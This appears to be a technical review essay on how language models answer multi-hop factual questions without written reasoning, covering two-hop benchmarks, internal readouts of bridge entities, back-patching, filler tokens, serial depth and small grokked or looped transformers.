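A companion test shows that questions become much harder when one lookup depends on the result of another. When asked for the sum of two facts, such as an atomic number and an age at death, Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. A model can retrieve those two facts in parallel. When asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, they scored 7.3% and 36.0%. Here the model must compute the sum before it can look up the element, and the bridge is again a number, the kind the 2024 models handled so badly.

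OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released later in 2026, can follow longer chains. On 24 handwritten questions, with at least 20 attempts at each, it was never worse than the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and often far better. Both models were prompted to answer immediately, and the interface reported no reasoning tokens in any attempt. Astra was right every time, and Sol never, when asked to name a well-known physicist given only that the first name begins with the same three letters as the grain in sake.

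Another group of questions comes from shortening a single chain step by step. The longest version goes from Albert Einstein's birth city to the longest river there, and then to the last national capital downstream. The remaining steps are the inventor that capital's airport is named after, the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and the element with that atomic number.

| Where the question starts | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
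|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |

Probably nobody has written about Einstein and this element together, and the scores rise as the prompt supplies more of the intermediate entities, as one would expect if Astra works through them. The 20% on the full chain is weaker evidence than it looks, because surnames are short and the answer must be one of a few light elements. Each result also comes from a single question, in some cases with only 20 attempts, so the results show what Astra can do but not how often it would succeed on a broad sample.

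### Facts that no model could have memorised

Filtering natural facts can never rule out every memorised link, but researchers can instead use facts that the model could not have linked before the test. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models on made-up facts for this reason in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They found the earlier evidence on latent reasoning mixed and inconclusive.

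*Physics of Language Models* (2026) instead puts the facts in the prompt. Three sentences give the birth years of three people, and three more each match a new person to one of the first three who was born in the same year. The prompt ends with a question about the birth year of one of the new people. To work out the answer, a model has to find the matching person and then that person's birth year. Picking one of the three years at random gives the right answer a third of the time.

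Most of the models tested were close to that level. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and they lost most of their advantage when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. Llama 3 8B answers 59% of MQuAKE's two-hop questions correctly when it knows both facts. Shortcuts may account for part of that difference, but the comparison is only suggestive because Llama 3 is a different model with its own training, and recalling a stored fact differs from finding a sentence in the prompt.

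The largest models do not have this weakness. Claude Opus 4.5 answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly when the prompt contained tables of all the possible facts and repeated both the tables and the question. *Physics of Language Models* itself states that latent two-hop reasoning only begins to develop in its largest runs and may well improve with scale.

### What a shortcut looks like inside the model

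If only some correct answers use the bridge entity, the model's internal vectors should differ between those answers and the rest. Yang, Sun and colleagues looked for this difference in LLaMA 2, using their separate sets of latent and shortcut questions.

The first intervention blocked attention from the answer position to the source entity. At its peak, this lowered the probability of the right answer by 40 to 50% in both sets. The effect was mostly in the middle and upper layers, and in slightly earlier layers for shortcuts. Both routes use the source entity, so blocking attention to it hardly distinguishes them.

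The contents of the vector at the source's last token were more informative. Yang, Sun and colleagues applied the logit lens to this vector, took the 1,000 highest-scoring words, and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the bridge entity. In latent questions, this share rose through the middle layers, and the bridge entity rose almost to the top of the ranking before dropping in the upper layers. In shortcut questions, they found no comparable signal, and the vectors looked much like those for an ordinary one-hop question about the source. Using a measure based on this difference, which they call the Attribute Rate Ratio, they correctly classified questions as latent or shortcut about 90% of the time.

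This is useful evidence that the two kinds of answer have different causes, but the 90% depends on labels from deletion tests, which have the weaknesses described above. The two sets may also differ in subject matter. If one contains more questions about countries, whose names are easy to read out, a classifier could score well just by recognising the topic. The contrast is imperfect even in the clearest example. The words for Machu Picchu include "Peru" in two spellings, while those for the Eiffel Tower include "Seine" and "Lyon" but not "France". The vector therefore holds something about France even in a supposed shortcut.

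### When the target appears before the bridge

Liu and colleagues argue that a model computes an answer by several routes at once, so it may use both latent reasoning and shortcuts on the same question. Their main evidence is layer-order inversion, their term for cases in which the target becomes readable at the answer position before the first bridge entity becomes readable at the source. The table gives their counts for individual questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly and for which Patchscopes could find both entities.

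| Hops | Questions | Target first | Target first or in the same layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37% | 43% |
| 3 | 185 | 46% | 59% |
| 4 | 116 | 70% | 80% |

Liu and colleagues write that two-hop questions show no inversion, which is true of the average layers but not of these individual cases. The rise between two and four hops is well outside the margin of error. The reversal is more limited in the averages, occurring only for Llama 3 at four hops. In GPT-J, the first bridge entity in four-hop questions still appeared before the target, at around layer 5 compared with around layer 9.

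Liu and colleagues explain inversion with their recall-and-extract account, which extends Geva and colleagues' account of one-hop recall. In this account, recall happens both across layers and along the prompt. At a single token, the MLPs in successive layers add facts related to what is already in the vector, so a song may lead to its singer and then to the singer's mother. Later tokens also have more context, which may be enough to recall the target even if no layer has resolved the bridge entity. Attention in the deeper layers then extracts whatever best fits the question.

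In their formal version, the probability of the answer is a sum over routes. For a two-hop prompt $x$, it comes to

$$P(e_3 \mid x) \approx P(\text{chain} \mid x)\,P(e_2 \mid e_1, r_1)\,P(e_3 \mid e_2, r_2) + P(\text{direct} \mid x)\,P(e_3 \mid \text{direct}, x) + \dots,$$

where the first term goes through the bridge entity, the second recalls the target directly, and the dots stand for any other routes.

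As an invented example, suppose the chain has a weight of 0.6 and each hop succeeds with probability 0.8, while the direct route has a weight of 0.4 and finds the answer with probability 0.3. The chain contributes $0.6 \times 0.8^2 = 0.384$ and the direct route 0.12, or about 24% of the total. With four hops and nothing else changed, the chain contributes only $0.6 \times 0.8^4 \approx 0.246$, and the direct route's share rises to about 33%. Direct recall would therefore account for a larger share of correct answers to longer questions simply because a longer chain has more hops that can fail.

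### Step by step, or recall and extract?

The step-by-step account treats the second hop as a computation that needs the result of the first. The two accounts lead to different expectations:

| | Step by step | Recall and extract |
|---|---|---|
| Order of appearance | The bridge entity comes before the target | The target can come first, especially in longer chains |
| Replacing the bridge entity | The answer changes to match | The answer may survive where direct recall is strong |
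| Adding a hop | The model needs more layers | Direct recall gains in importance |

Inversion supports the recall-and-extract account only if the early target is more than a chance match in the random text that Patchscopes tends to produce from early layers. If the answers to longer questions are more often countries or continents, the target will seem to appear early more often, whatever the model is doing. Liu and colleagues also do not describe any filter to remove questions that a model could answer from part of the prompt.

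The two main pieces of evidence also come from different models. The average order reversed only in Llama 3, while early-layer damage near the end of the question mattered mainly in GPT-J. That damage came from noise added to the source entity, so the test detects only information that came from the source. The target may therefore become readable around layer 4 at Llama 3's answer position with little information from the source. A guess based on words like "capital" or "continent" would produce the same result. The late handoff in Llama 3 also suggests that most of the information about the source arrives much later.

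Editing the bridge entity is a better test, because it doesn't depend on when a word becomes readable. The results support the step-by-step account for many two-hop questions, since swapping the bridge entity usually redirected the answer in both Gemma and Claude. When it didn't, the model may have relied on direct recall, or the edit may have failed. Direct recall clearly happens in some cases. Lindsey and colleagues saw a direct route from the question to "Austin" alongside the one through Texas, and Liu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models could still answer some multi-hop questions after researchers removed the first fact.

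The clearest evidence of what an extra hop requires comes from small models trained from scratch. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* found that as the number of hops increases, the number of layers a GPT-2-style model needs grows linearly and the amount of training data it needs grows exponentially. The paper also gives a theoretical reason why the extra depth is necessary. However, its models were trained on controlled data, without web text from which they could learn convenient associations, so the results show what a model needs when it can't take such shortcuts.

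Some of Liu and colleagues' own results are consistent with the model taking the hops in sequence. They compared the vectors at the source's last token in a multi-hop question with those in the corresponding one-hop questions. Over successive layers, the multi-hop vectors gradually came to resemble those for the later hops more than those for the earlier ones. The sum over routes can explain this by giving the chain a large weight, but it could explain almost any result, because nobody has measured the weights. It is still a useful reminder that a single correct answer can have more than one cause.

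The two accounts also differ on why models fail when they know all the facts. On questions the models failed, Liu and colleagues found that entities from later hops were less often readable in the early layers, particularly at the answer position, and that the target often did not become more readable than the bridge entities in the deeper layers. They conclude that the model recalled too little or extracted too weakly. On the step-by-step account, the same results could mean that the first hop finished too late for the second to finish.

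## Failure because the bridge entity is resolved too late

A model can recall that Stevie Wonder sang "Superstition" and that his mother was called Lula, yet fail to name the mother of the singer of "Superstition". If it takes the hops one after the other, timing could be the reason. The model must identify Stevie Wonder before it can look up his mother, and its layers run once, in a fixed order. If it identifies him only after the layers that store the fact about his mother have run, it cannot go back to them. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran et al., 2024) proposed this explanation.

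### A deadline for the first hop

Let $r$ be the layer at which a position first holds the bridge entity in a usable form, and let $S$ be the set of layers whose weights can supply the second fact. The second hop can succeed at that position only if at least one of those layers is still to come:

$$r < \max S.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 32-layer model stores the name of Stevie Wonder's mother in the MLPs of layers 8 to 14. When the prompt names him, the model has assembled his name by layer 5, so all seven layers can contribute. When the prompt says "the singer of 'Superstition'", the model must process the title before it can retrieve the singer. If it identifies him by layer 7, all seven layers can still contribute. If it identifies him at layer 12, only layers 13 and 14 can, and the signal for "Lula" may be too weak to exceed the signals for other names. If it identifies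 him at layer 16, it can no longer retrieve his mother's name, even though half the network has yet to run.

The model must also resolve the bridge entity before attention moves information from the description position to the answer position. If attention does this at layer 14, and Stevie Wonder appears at the description position only at layer 16, the answer position receives a vector without him. Biran and colleagues allow for both of these failures, and also for a model that runs out of layers. Adding layers at the top of the network would help in that last case, but not when the needed fact is stored only in layers 8 to 14.

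How strict the deadline is depends on how widely a model spreads its facts. Hochman and colleagues found backup paths for one-hop recall that ended deep in the network, which would make $\max S$ large and the deadline lenient. But their main result suggests a stricter deadline, since LLaMA 3.1 8B needed to process a named entity only up to about layer 5 on average. Patchscopes first detects the bridge entity in the closely related LLaMA 3 8B around layer 9, even when the model answers correctly, so either the entity is present before Patchscopes can detect it or later layers can also do the lookup.

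Inserting an entity at a chosen layer measures the deadline more directly. *Patchscopes* reports a small experiment of this kind on Vicuna 13B, a 40-layer chat model, using 46 questions for which the model could recall each fact separately. A vector representing the bridge entity worked best when inserted between layers 6 and 16. Later insertions did little, presumably because the model had already processed the second relation and copied the result to the last position. The deadline seems to fall much later in Gemma-3-4B, where swaps by Zahedi and colleagues still redirected most answers at layer 21 of 34. Those swaps were stronger than the original signal, so a bridge entity that the model resolved itself at layer 21 might have less effect. Even so, the state is readable from about layer 7, so most bridge entities in that model would arrive many layers before the deadline.

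### Do failures resolve the bridge entity later?

If lateness causes failures, the bridge entity should appear at a later layer when the model fails than when it answers correctly. Biran and colleagues compared the two, using 202 to 595 failures per model in which the model had answered both one-hop questions correctly. Each cell of the table gives the figure for correct answers first, then the figure for failures. The last column is the mean layer at which any of their three methods first detected information passing from the description position to the answer position.

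| Model (number of layers) | Bridge entity found at description position | Mean layer where it first appears | Mean layer of first detected transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 56% / 41% | 8.9 / 9.1 | 12.8 / 8.1 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 49% / 48% | 7.7 / 7.4 | 15.5 / 17.0 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 46% / 46% | 8.9 / 11.9 | 10.2 / 7.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 63% / 57% | 27.1 / 29.2 | 29.1 / 20.1 |
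| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75% / 78% | 5.4 / 4.9 | 11.9 / 8.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73% / 61% | 5.0 / 6.3 | 11.2 / 9.3 |

The bridge entity appears later in failures than in successes in four of the six models, and earlier in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B. Most of the differences are small. The gap of 0.2 layers in LLaMA 2 7B could easily be noise, and the two-layer gap in LLaMA 3 70B is less than 3% of the model's depth. Only LLaMA 3 8B shows a sizeable delay, of three layers out of 32. Even there, the bridge entity in failures appears by layer 12 on average, well before the handoff at layers 20 to 22 that another study measured in the same model on one-hop questions.

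Biran and colleagues conclude that the bridge entity generally resolves later in failures. These averages are not enough to show that late resolution explains failures in general. A small delay could still matter if the model had few layers to spare, and an average can hide a group of very late cases. But the successes and failures also involve different questions, so late resolution and failure could occur together without one causing the other. For example, a song's obscurity may slow the first hop, and the model may separately know little about its singer.

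The transfer column also gives the idea some support. In five of the six models, the first detected transfer comes earlier in failures than in successes. In LLaMA 2 7B and both LLaMA 3 models, it comes before the average layer at which the bridge entity appears in failures, but after it in successes. This would be expected if information moved from the description to the answer position too soon. However, transfers were detected differently in successes and failures. When the model had answered correctly, blocking attention had to make it lose that answer to count as a detection, whereas any change in the generated text counted when it had failed. A low-confidence wrong answer would change easily, and so would produce early detections whether or not information had moved too soon.

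Patchscopes could also decode the target entity at the answer position in 33 to 65% of failures, compared with 71 to 86% of successes. Some of the detections in failures will be false positives, since the method is lenient. The rest are hard to reconcile with the claim that the second lookup never took place, because the model seems to have retrieved the right answer and then given another one.

### Back-patching

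Biran and colleagues tested their explanation with a method they call back-patching. They ran a prompt the model had answered incorrectly and saved the vector at one position after some layer $\ell_s$. They then ran the same prompt again and, at the same position, replaced the vector after an earlier layer $\ell_t$ with the saved one, so that the layers after $\ell_t$ processed the saved vector. The method requires no training, and the researcher doesn't need to know what the bridge entity is.

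By the end of the second run, the computation has passed through

$$\ell_s + (L - \ell_t) = L + (\ell_s - \ell_t)$$

layers, where $L$ is the number of layers in the model. In a 32-layer model, moving a vector from layer 20 back to layer 8 gives a total of 44. In the Stevie Wonder example, a vector that acquired him at layer 16 could return to layer 7 and meet layers 8 to 14 with his identity already in place.

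The table gives the share of failures that back-patching corrected, along with the number of ways to choose a later and an earlier layer.

| Model | Possible layer pairs | Corrected at description position | Corrected at answer position |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 496 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 780 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 496 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 3,160 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 496 | 66% | 56% |
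| Pythia 12B | 630 | 63% | 62% |

A failure counts as corrected if any pair of layers produces the right answer, so these rates are a ceiling. They measure how often a useful pair exists, but finding that pair requires already knowing the answer. The method also needs a control, because with hundreds of attempts per question, some could succeed by chance. If each of 496 pairs had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer, the search would succeed for $1 - 0.999^{496} \approx 39\%$ of questions. This isn't an estimate of the true chance rate, because neighbouring pairs have similar effects and the attempts are therefore far from independent.

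Back-patching could plausibly correct some answers by accident. The target is often already readable at the answer position, where almost any disturbance that weakens the model's wrong answer might lead it to output the right one. Biran and colleagues also report that back-patching preserved 100% of previously correct answers, but an answer counts as preserved if just one pair of source and target layers leaves it correct, and moving a vector back by a single layer will usually change very little.

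The natural control is to insert a vector from an unrelated prompt at the same layers and search just as widely. Biran and colleagues report no such test, so it is unclear how much of the recovery is accidental.

The effect is smaller when the layers are fixed in advance. *Auto-Patching* (Jan, Tahory and colleagues, 2025) always moved vectors in LLaMA 2 7B from layer 15 to layer 8 and used a classifier to choose the positions. On 1,024 two-hop questions from MuSiQue, a question-answering benchmark, accuracy rose from 18.5% to 23.6%, while chain of thought reached 27.4%. The gain is about 6% of the questions the model had failed, compared with just over 40% for the same model in the search over all pairs. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Jan and colleagues did not restrict the test to facts the model knew, and their figure is a net gain that subtracts any answers the patch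 spoiled. Their classifier chose nearly every position, so in effect the model ran seven of its layers twice on almost the whole prompt. The modest gain is evidence that some failures respond to more processing.

In LLaMA 2 13B, the successful back-patches at the description position mostly took their vectors from lower layers. Biran and colleagues interpret this as another attempt at the first hop, so these cases point to an unfinished first hop more than to a late bridge entity. At the answer position, the successful patches tended to move vectors from upper layers to lower ones, as expected if the bridge entity was resolved too late. Across models, though, longer delays do not correspond to higher recovery rates. Pythia 6.9B has the highest rate, 66%, although its bridge entities appeared slightly earlier in failures than in successes. LLaMA 3 8B has the longest delay and one of the lowest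 rates at the description position.

Other explanations of failure also fit the same results. Liu and colleagues suggest that back-patching restores the early, broad recall of facts from later hops, which could happen even if the bridge entity was not resolved late. Balesni and colleagues suspect that the bridge entity emerges in a form that works for producing its name but not for a further lookup. Sending a vector back through earlier layers gives it more processing, which might change its form as well as give it more time. Back-patching simultaneously changes the available depth, the layers that process the vector, and when other positions can read it, so its success cannot show which of these changes fixed the failure.

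### When the bridge entity never appears

In 22 to 59% of failures, depending on the model, Patchscopes did not detect the bridge entity at the description position in any layer. These may be the simplest failures, in which the model never resolved "the performer of Imagine" to John Lennon. The model had correctly completed "The performer of Imagine is" when given that prompt alone, so the fact was not missing, but the longer prompt might have prevented its recall.

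The readout also misses bridge entities that must have been there, unless a large share of correct answers bypass them: it found nothing in 25 to 54% of successes. A rough calculation can separate the two causes. Let $d_c$ be the share of correct answers in which Patchscopes finds the bridge entity, and $d_f$ the share of failures. If every correct answer used the bridge entity, and the readout detects a resolved one equally often in both groups, the share of failures in which the first hop did not happen is

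$$u = 1 - \frac{d_f}{d_c}.$$

For LLaMA 2 7B, this gives $1 - 0.41/0.56$, or about 27%. The result is 16% for Pythia 12B, 10% for LLaMA 3 70B, 2% for LLaMA 2 13B and zero for the other two models. These figures are probably too low. If some correct answers came from shortcuts, the readout must detect resolved bridge entities more reliably than $d_c$ suggests, so a failure with no detected bridge entity is stronger evidence that the first hop failed. Some failed first hops would also be missed if Patchscopes output the bridge entity by chance. The true share could approach 59% for LLaMA 2 7B, but the data are not strong evidence that every undetected bridge entity was unresolved.

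A third possibility is that the model resolves the bridge entity only at the answer position. It would normally complete the one-hop prompt "The performer of Imagine is" this way, with attention extracting the performer's identity and moving it to "is" around the handoff, about two thirds of the way up in LLaMA 3 8B. If the model did the same in the two-hop prompt, the description position might never contain John Lennon's identity in readable form, and the model would have only ten or so layers left to find his wife once that identity reached the answer position. This would be the clearest case of late resolution, and a search at the description position would miss it.

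In some of its errors, Gemma gave the state ("Florida") instead of its capital. It had evidently completed the first hop and output the result. This could happen because the model resolved the bridge entity too late for another lookup, or because it resolved the entity in time but the later layers could not use it.

### Why extra tokens add width and no depth

A different test puts filler tokens, which are meaningless text such as dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. The model processes these tokens but writes nothing of its own before it answers. This gives it more token positions at which to compute, but no more layers.

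The added tokens cannot lengthen the chain of steps behind the answer. At each layer, a position can draw only on vectors that the previous layer produced, at its own position and earlier ones. Let $D(i,\ell)$ be the greatest number of layers in any chain of computation that ends in the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. At the input, $D(i,0) = 0$, and each layer adds one step to the longest chain it can read:

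$$D(i,\ell) = 1 + \max_{j \le i} D(j,\ell-1).$$

Therefore, $D(i,\ell) = \ell$ at every position. A 32-layer model's answer takes at most 32 sequential layer steps, however long the prompt is. More tokens add more chains of that length, which run in parallel.

Written reasoning escapes this limit, because the model feeds each word it writes back in at the bottom. An answer after $m$ written tokens can rest on up to $(m+1)L$ layer steps. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define a related measure: the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an interpretable step such as a written thought. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* gives an approximate formula for a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of width $d$ and a prompt of $n$ tokens:

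$$L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 n\rceil + 17\big).$$

This total counts the small arithmetic steps inside each layer. For 32 layers and a width of 4,096, lengthening the prompt from 100 to 400 tokens raises it from 2,304 to 2,368, less than 3%. The total rises because attention has more terms to add, but the extra steps do not let the model do another lookup.

Extra width can still help. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, prove that filler lets transformers of fixed depth compute functions that they otherwise could not, because the added positions can act as extra gates in a circuit. They also prove that filler cannot generally replace depth. For any depth $l$, transformers of some greater depth $m$ can compute functions that those of depth $l$ cannot, even when both may use an amount of filler that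 grows polynomially with the input. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) similarly finds that filler controls the width of the computation, while repeated passes through the layers control its depth. These theorems concern families of problems that grow in size. A two-hop question needs only a fixed number of steps, so the theorems do not imply that a model with dozens of layers has too few to answer it.

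### What filler and repetition do for two-hop questions

If resolving the bridge entity too late were the only problem, filler should help little. Suppose the representation of Stevie Wonder first appears at the description position at layer 16. Attention can carry that information to a filler position only from layer 17 onwards, so it is still unavailable in layers 8 to 14.

But filler helps the strongest models considerably. In the January 2026 test that chains facts through numbers, counting from 1 to 300 after the question raised two-hop accuracy from 46% to 60% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 17% to 31% for Claude Opus 4. Each gained 14 points, equal to 26% of the questions Gemini had failed and 17% of those Opus 4 had failed. On three-hop questions, Gemini rose from 18% to 34% and Opus 4 from 5% to 7%. Repeating the question several times worked about as well as filler. *Let's Think Dot by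 Dot* (2024) reports that two older models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler on common question-answering and maths benchmarks.

A fixed shortage of layers cannot explain the failures that filler corrects, unless the extra positions let the model reach the answer in fewer successive steps. In principle, they could. To find the element whose atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, a model could use early layers at the filler positions to retrieve the elements for many plausible ages, while other positions work out that Tesla died at 86. Attention at a later layer could then select radon from the results, so the second fact would not have to wait for the first. No one has shown that models do this. Filler could also help more simply, by giving the model several more positions at which to attempt the first hop, none of which also has to represent the source entity. If one of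 them succeeds at an earlier layer, the bridge entity is resolved in time for the second hop.

When the question is repeated, the words "mother" and "singer" in the second copy can attend to the title in the first, so the model can start combining the relations with the song several tokens sooner. It still cannot send the result from a late layer of the first copy into an early layer of the second.

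In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied what happens at the filler positions inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In one task, the model must retrieve a name and then give one of its letters, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. Filler raised accuracy on this task from 61% to 70% in DeepSeek and from 69% to 75% in Kimi. The second step is spelling rather than factual recall, but the task still depends on an unnamed bridge entity. Filler before the question did not help on any of their tasks, as expected if the added positions need information from the question.

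The clearest evidence about depth comes from small systems of equations in which each value depends on the one before. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61%. Without filler, the logit lens showed the values in order at the answer position, with the first ones in earlier layers and the final one in later layers. With 25 dots, the values appeared in the same order of depth but were spread across the filler positions. The model seems to have carried out much the same sequence over more positions, which agrees with the derivation. Brauer and colleagues base this on a visual comparison for a single task, so the evidence is only suggestive.

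They also showed that the answer depends on what these positions hold. On questions that add a given number to one recalled fact, they replaced the information that attention reads at the filler positions with that from a question about a different fact. The other question's answer then rose from a typical rank of 96 to 11, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. When DeepSeek had to add two recalled numbers and got the sum wrong, both numbers were usually still readable, while the sum was not. The model had retrieved the two facts but failed to combine them, even though it could look them up in parallel.

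Extra text can raise accuracy for reasons other than extra computation. Repeating the question raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on sums of two facts from 64.7% to 84.7% when the prompt contained no worked examples. With ten examples and repetition, it scored 85.7%, so repetition may help partly by making the task clearer, as examples do. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a more extreme case from a multiplication test with Qwen3-235B. A filler of Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5 points, while the names of animals, fruits or colours reduced it to almost zero, apparently by prompting another kind of response. On maths problems with Opus 4.5, however, counting, dots and dummy Latin text each raised accuracy by five or six points, and the prompt's description of the filler made little difference. A change in the prompt's tone is therefore unlikely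 to explain all of the benefit.

Comparing recall from memory with the use of facts in the prompt gives further evidence against a pure depth limit. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with written reasoning turned off, on questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" From memory, the models answered only 37 to 64% of two-hop questions, although they knew every fact involved. When the prompt stated the facts under invented names, among sixteen decoy chains, they answered all of the two-hop questions and at least 94% of the three-hop ones. The models therefore evidently have enough layers for several dependent steps.

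This result is compatible with a narrower version of the lateness argument, limited to facts stored in the weights. Attention can find a fact in the prompt at any layer with suitable heads, whereas a fact in the weights is available only at the layers that store it. The model can also combine some facts in the prompt before it reaches the question. Some two-step problems remain hard even with the facts in the prompt. Given a list of the links in a random network, the same three models named a point exactly two links away only 9 to 40% of the time, though that task involves more than following one chain because the models must also rule out the direct neighbours.

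## Failure because later layers cannot use the bridge entity

A model may identify Stevie Wonder with many layers left and still fail to name his mother. This happens if the remaining layers can turn his representation into the words "Stevie Wonder" but cannot use it to look up a fact about him. This ability depends on training, and outsiders rarely know which facts a commercial model was trained on or in what combinations. Much of the evidence therefore comes from small transformers whose training data the researchers wrote.

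### A second copy of the facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) established the design that these experiments follow in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations and gave each entity 20 random facts, 40,000 in all. Each fact is a sequence of three tokens: an entity, a relation and another entity. A two-hop question consists of a source entity and two relations, analogous to "'Superstition' singer mother", and the model has to supply the target entity.

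The training data for an eight-layer, GPT-2-style transformer included every fact on its own. It also included two-hop examples, but these used only 95% of the facts, here called combined facts. The other 5%, here called isolated facts, never appeared in a two-hop example.

After about 14,000 steps, the model fitted its training data but could answer fewer than 10% of new two-hop questions about combined facts. After about 50 times as much training, it answered almost all of them. Researchers call this late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking". On questions built from isolated facts, the model showed no progress even after two million steps.

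Using the logit lens and activation patching, Wang and colleagues found that the lower layers had retrieved the bridge entity by layer 5, at the position of the first relation. The upper layers then combined the bridge entity with the second relation to retrieve the target. Since a standard transformer has different weights in every layer, the upper layers need their own copy of each fact they retrieve.

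Storing these copies is cheaper than memorising every two-hop answer. With $N$ single facts and $M$ two-hop training examples, the numbers of items to store are roughly

$$N_{\text{memorise}} = N + M, \qquad N_{\text{two-step}} \le 2N.$$

In one setting, with 40,000 facts and 273,600 two-hop examples, memorizing everything means storing 313,600 items, while storing each fact in both the lower and upper layers takes at most 80,000. Over a long training run, weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, favours the solution that stores fewer items. But training does not reward the model for copying an isolated fact into its upper layers, because no training example needs it there.

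The long delay is not essential. With 18 two-hop examples per combined fact, the model reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting its training data. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), a study of transformers that share weights between layers, reports that grokking and the formation of a two-step circuit can each happen without the other.

This explanation resembles the lateness argument, since the bridge entity appears after the layers that hold the isolated fact. But the cause here is how the model learned the second fact, and resolving the first hop earlier would help only if the bridge entity appeared early enough for those layers to use it. The same kind of transformer did generalise to isolated facts when it compared an attribute of two entities, a task in which neither lookup depends on the other's result.

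### Which of the two facts must be familiar

Wang and colleagues tested questions in which both facts were combined or both were isolated. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same kind of data and model, and added questions with one fact of each kind.

| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| combined | combined | 100% |
| isolated | combined | over 80% |
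| combined | isolated | close to 0% |
| isolated | isolated | close to 0% |

The model can answer a question that joins two facts it has never seen together, as long as the second fact has appeared in another two-hop example. The first fact doesn't need to have appeared in one. If the second fact hasn't, the model fails, even though it can recall both facts separately.

To explain why an isolated first fact does so little harm, Zhang and colleagues tested whether different facts lead to the same representation of a bridge entity. In a two-hop training question, they replaced the layer-5 vector at the first relation with the vector from a single fact about the same entity. In the running example, the vector for Stevie Wonder would come from "'I Wish' singer" instead of "'Superstition' singer". If the model still names his mother, the two vectors are interchangeable.

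Early in training, these replacements usually failed. Vectors from combined facts became interchangeable as accuracy rose on new questions about combined facts. Vectors from isolated facts became interchangeable later, as accuracy rose on questions with an isolated first fact. Replacing the vector with random noise damaged the answers, which confirms that the model needed it. The matching timing is only a correlation, but it supports the view that the lower layers produce a usable bridge entity even from a fact that appeared only in isolation during training.

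The upper layers treat single facts quite differently. For "Stevie Wonder mother", the lower layers have already retrieved Lula by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to output the name. Zhang and colleagues tested this by fitting a single matrix $W$ to predict the final vector from an earlier one at the same position:

$$h^{L} \approx W h^{\ell}.$$

The prediction from layer 5 was almost perfect for single facts but clearly worse for two-hop questions, for which it improved only gradually in later layers.

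The test itself partly causes the difference, because in a two-hop question the bridge entity is still at another position and attention has to fetch it. Zhang and colleagues ran a second test that is easier to interpret, blocking attention from the last relation to the token before it, three layers at a time. For single facts, blocking it in the lower layers seriously impaired recall, while blocking it in layers 6 to 8 had little effect. For two-hop questions, blocking it in the lower layers had almost no effect, while blocking it in layers 6 to 8 reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Training on a single fact therefore trains the lower layers to look it up, but trains the upper layers only to turn a finished answer into output. Errors such as Gemma's "Florida" would fit this pattern, though a bridge entity that appears late could also cause them.

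### Two repairs inside the model

If the upper layers lack the isolated facts, teaching them those facts directly should help. Zhang and colleagues did this after ordinary training. They collected the layer-5 vectors for every entity and relation from two-hop examples, fed the entity-relation pairs for isolated facts straight into layer 6, and trained the upper layers to output the right entity for each pair. They gave the model no new two-hop questions, and they alternated this extra training with ordinary training to preserve the model's existing abilities.

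Accuracy rose substantially on both types of question with an isolated second fact. The extra training took 7,750 steps, compared with 3.5 million for the original training. This result is the strongest evidence for the proposed explanation, because the extra training changed only the upper layers and supplied only the facts that those layers supposedly lacked.

Their other remedy is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once on its own output. In the eight-layer version, the top four layers use the same weights as the bottom four. A fact learned in the lower half is then available in the upper half, as long as the bridge entity arrives in a form those weights can use.

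Zhang and colleagues found that looping made the vector for an inferred bridge entity more similar to the vector for the same entity when the text names it. The cosine similarity between the inferred vector at layer 5 and the named entity's vector at layer 1 was −0.003 in the standard model, where the two were essentially unrelated, and 0.81 in the looped model. For the second relation, the corresponding similarity rose from 0.31 to 0.85.

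The table gives the looped models' accuracy on artificial symbols and on sentences based on facts from Wikidata.

| Model and data | Both facts combined | Only first isolated | Only second isolated | Both isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, symbols | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, symbols | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, sentences | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, sentences | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

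Zhang and colleagues report lower figures for a looped GPT-style model on symbols, about 80% when only the first fact was isolated and 60% when both were. Looped models with more layers did better, which may explain the difference. A four-layer version reached only about 10% when both facts were isolated.

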